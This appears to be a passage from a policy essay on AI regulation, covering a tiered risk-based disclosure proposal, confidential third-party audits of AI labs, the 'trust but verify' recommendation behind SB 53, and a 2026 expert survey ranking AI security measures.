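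Arnold would regulate models according to their risk. Developers of low-risk models would disclose very little. For intermediate models, labs would have to publish safety evaluations while the state enforced secrecy about weights and new algorithms. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances, and the government would classify the methods used to build these models. The rules for intermediate models depend on separating safety results from capability methods, so regulators would have the same difficulty as labs with a technique like RLHF.

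Confidential inspection avoids some of these problems. An auditor could examine how a lab protects its training methods, which neither state law requires it to describe, and report on the protection without revealing the methods. Bommasani and colleagues, whose work helped shape SB 53, recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which independent parties check what companies say about safety. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Trusted systems for sharing reports of threats and breaches came second in importance, and methods for auditing labs came seventh. Three of the study's 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI labs, although RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.
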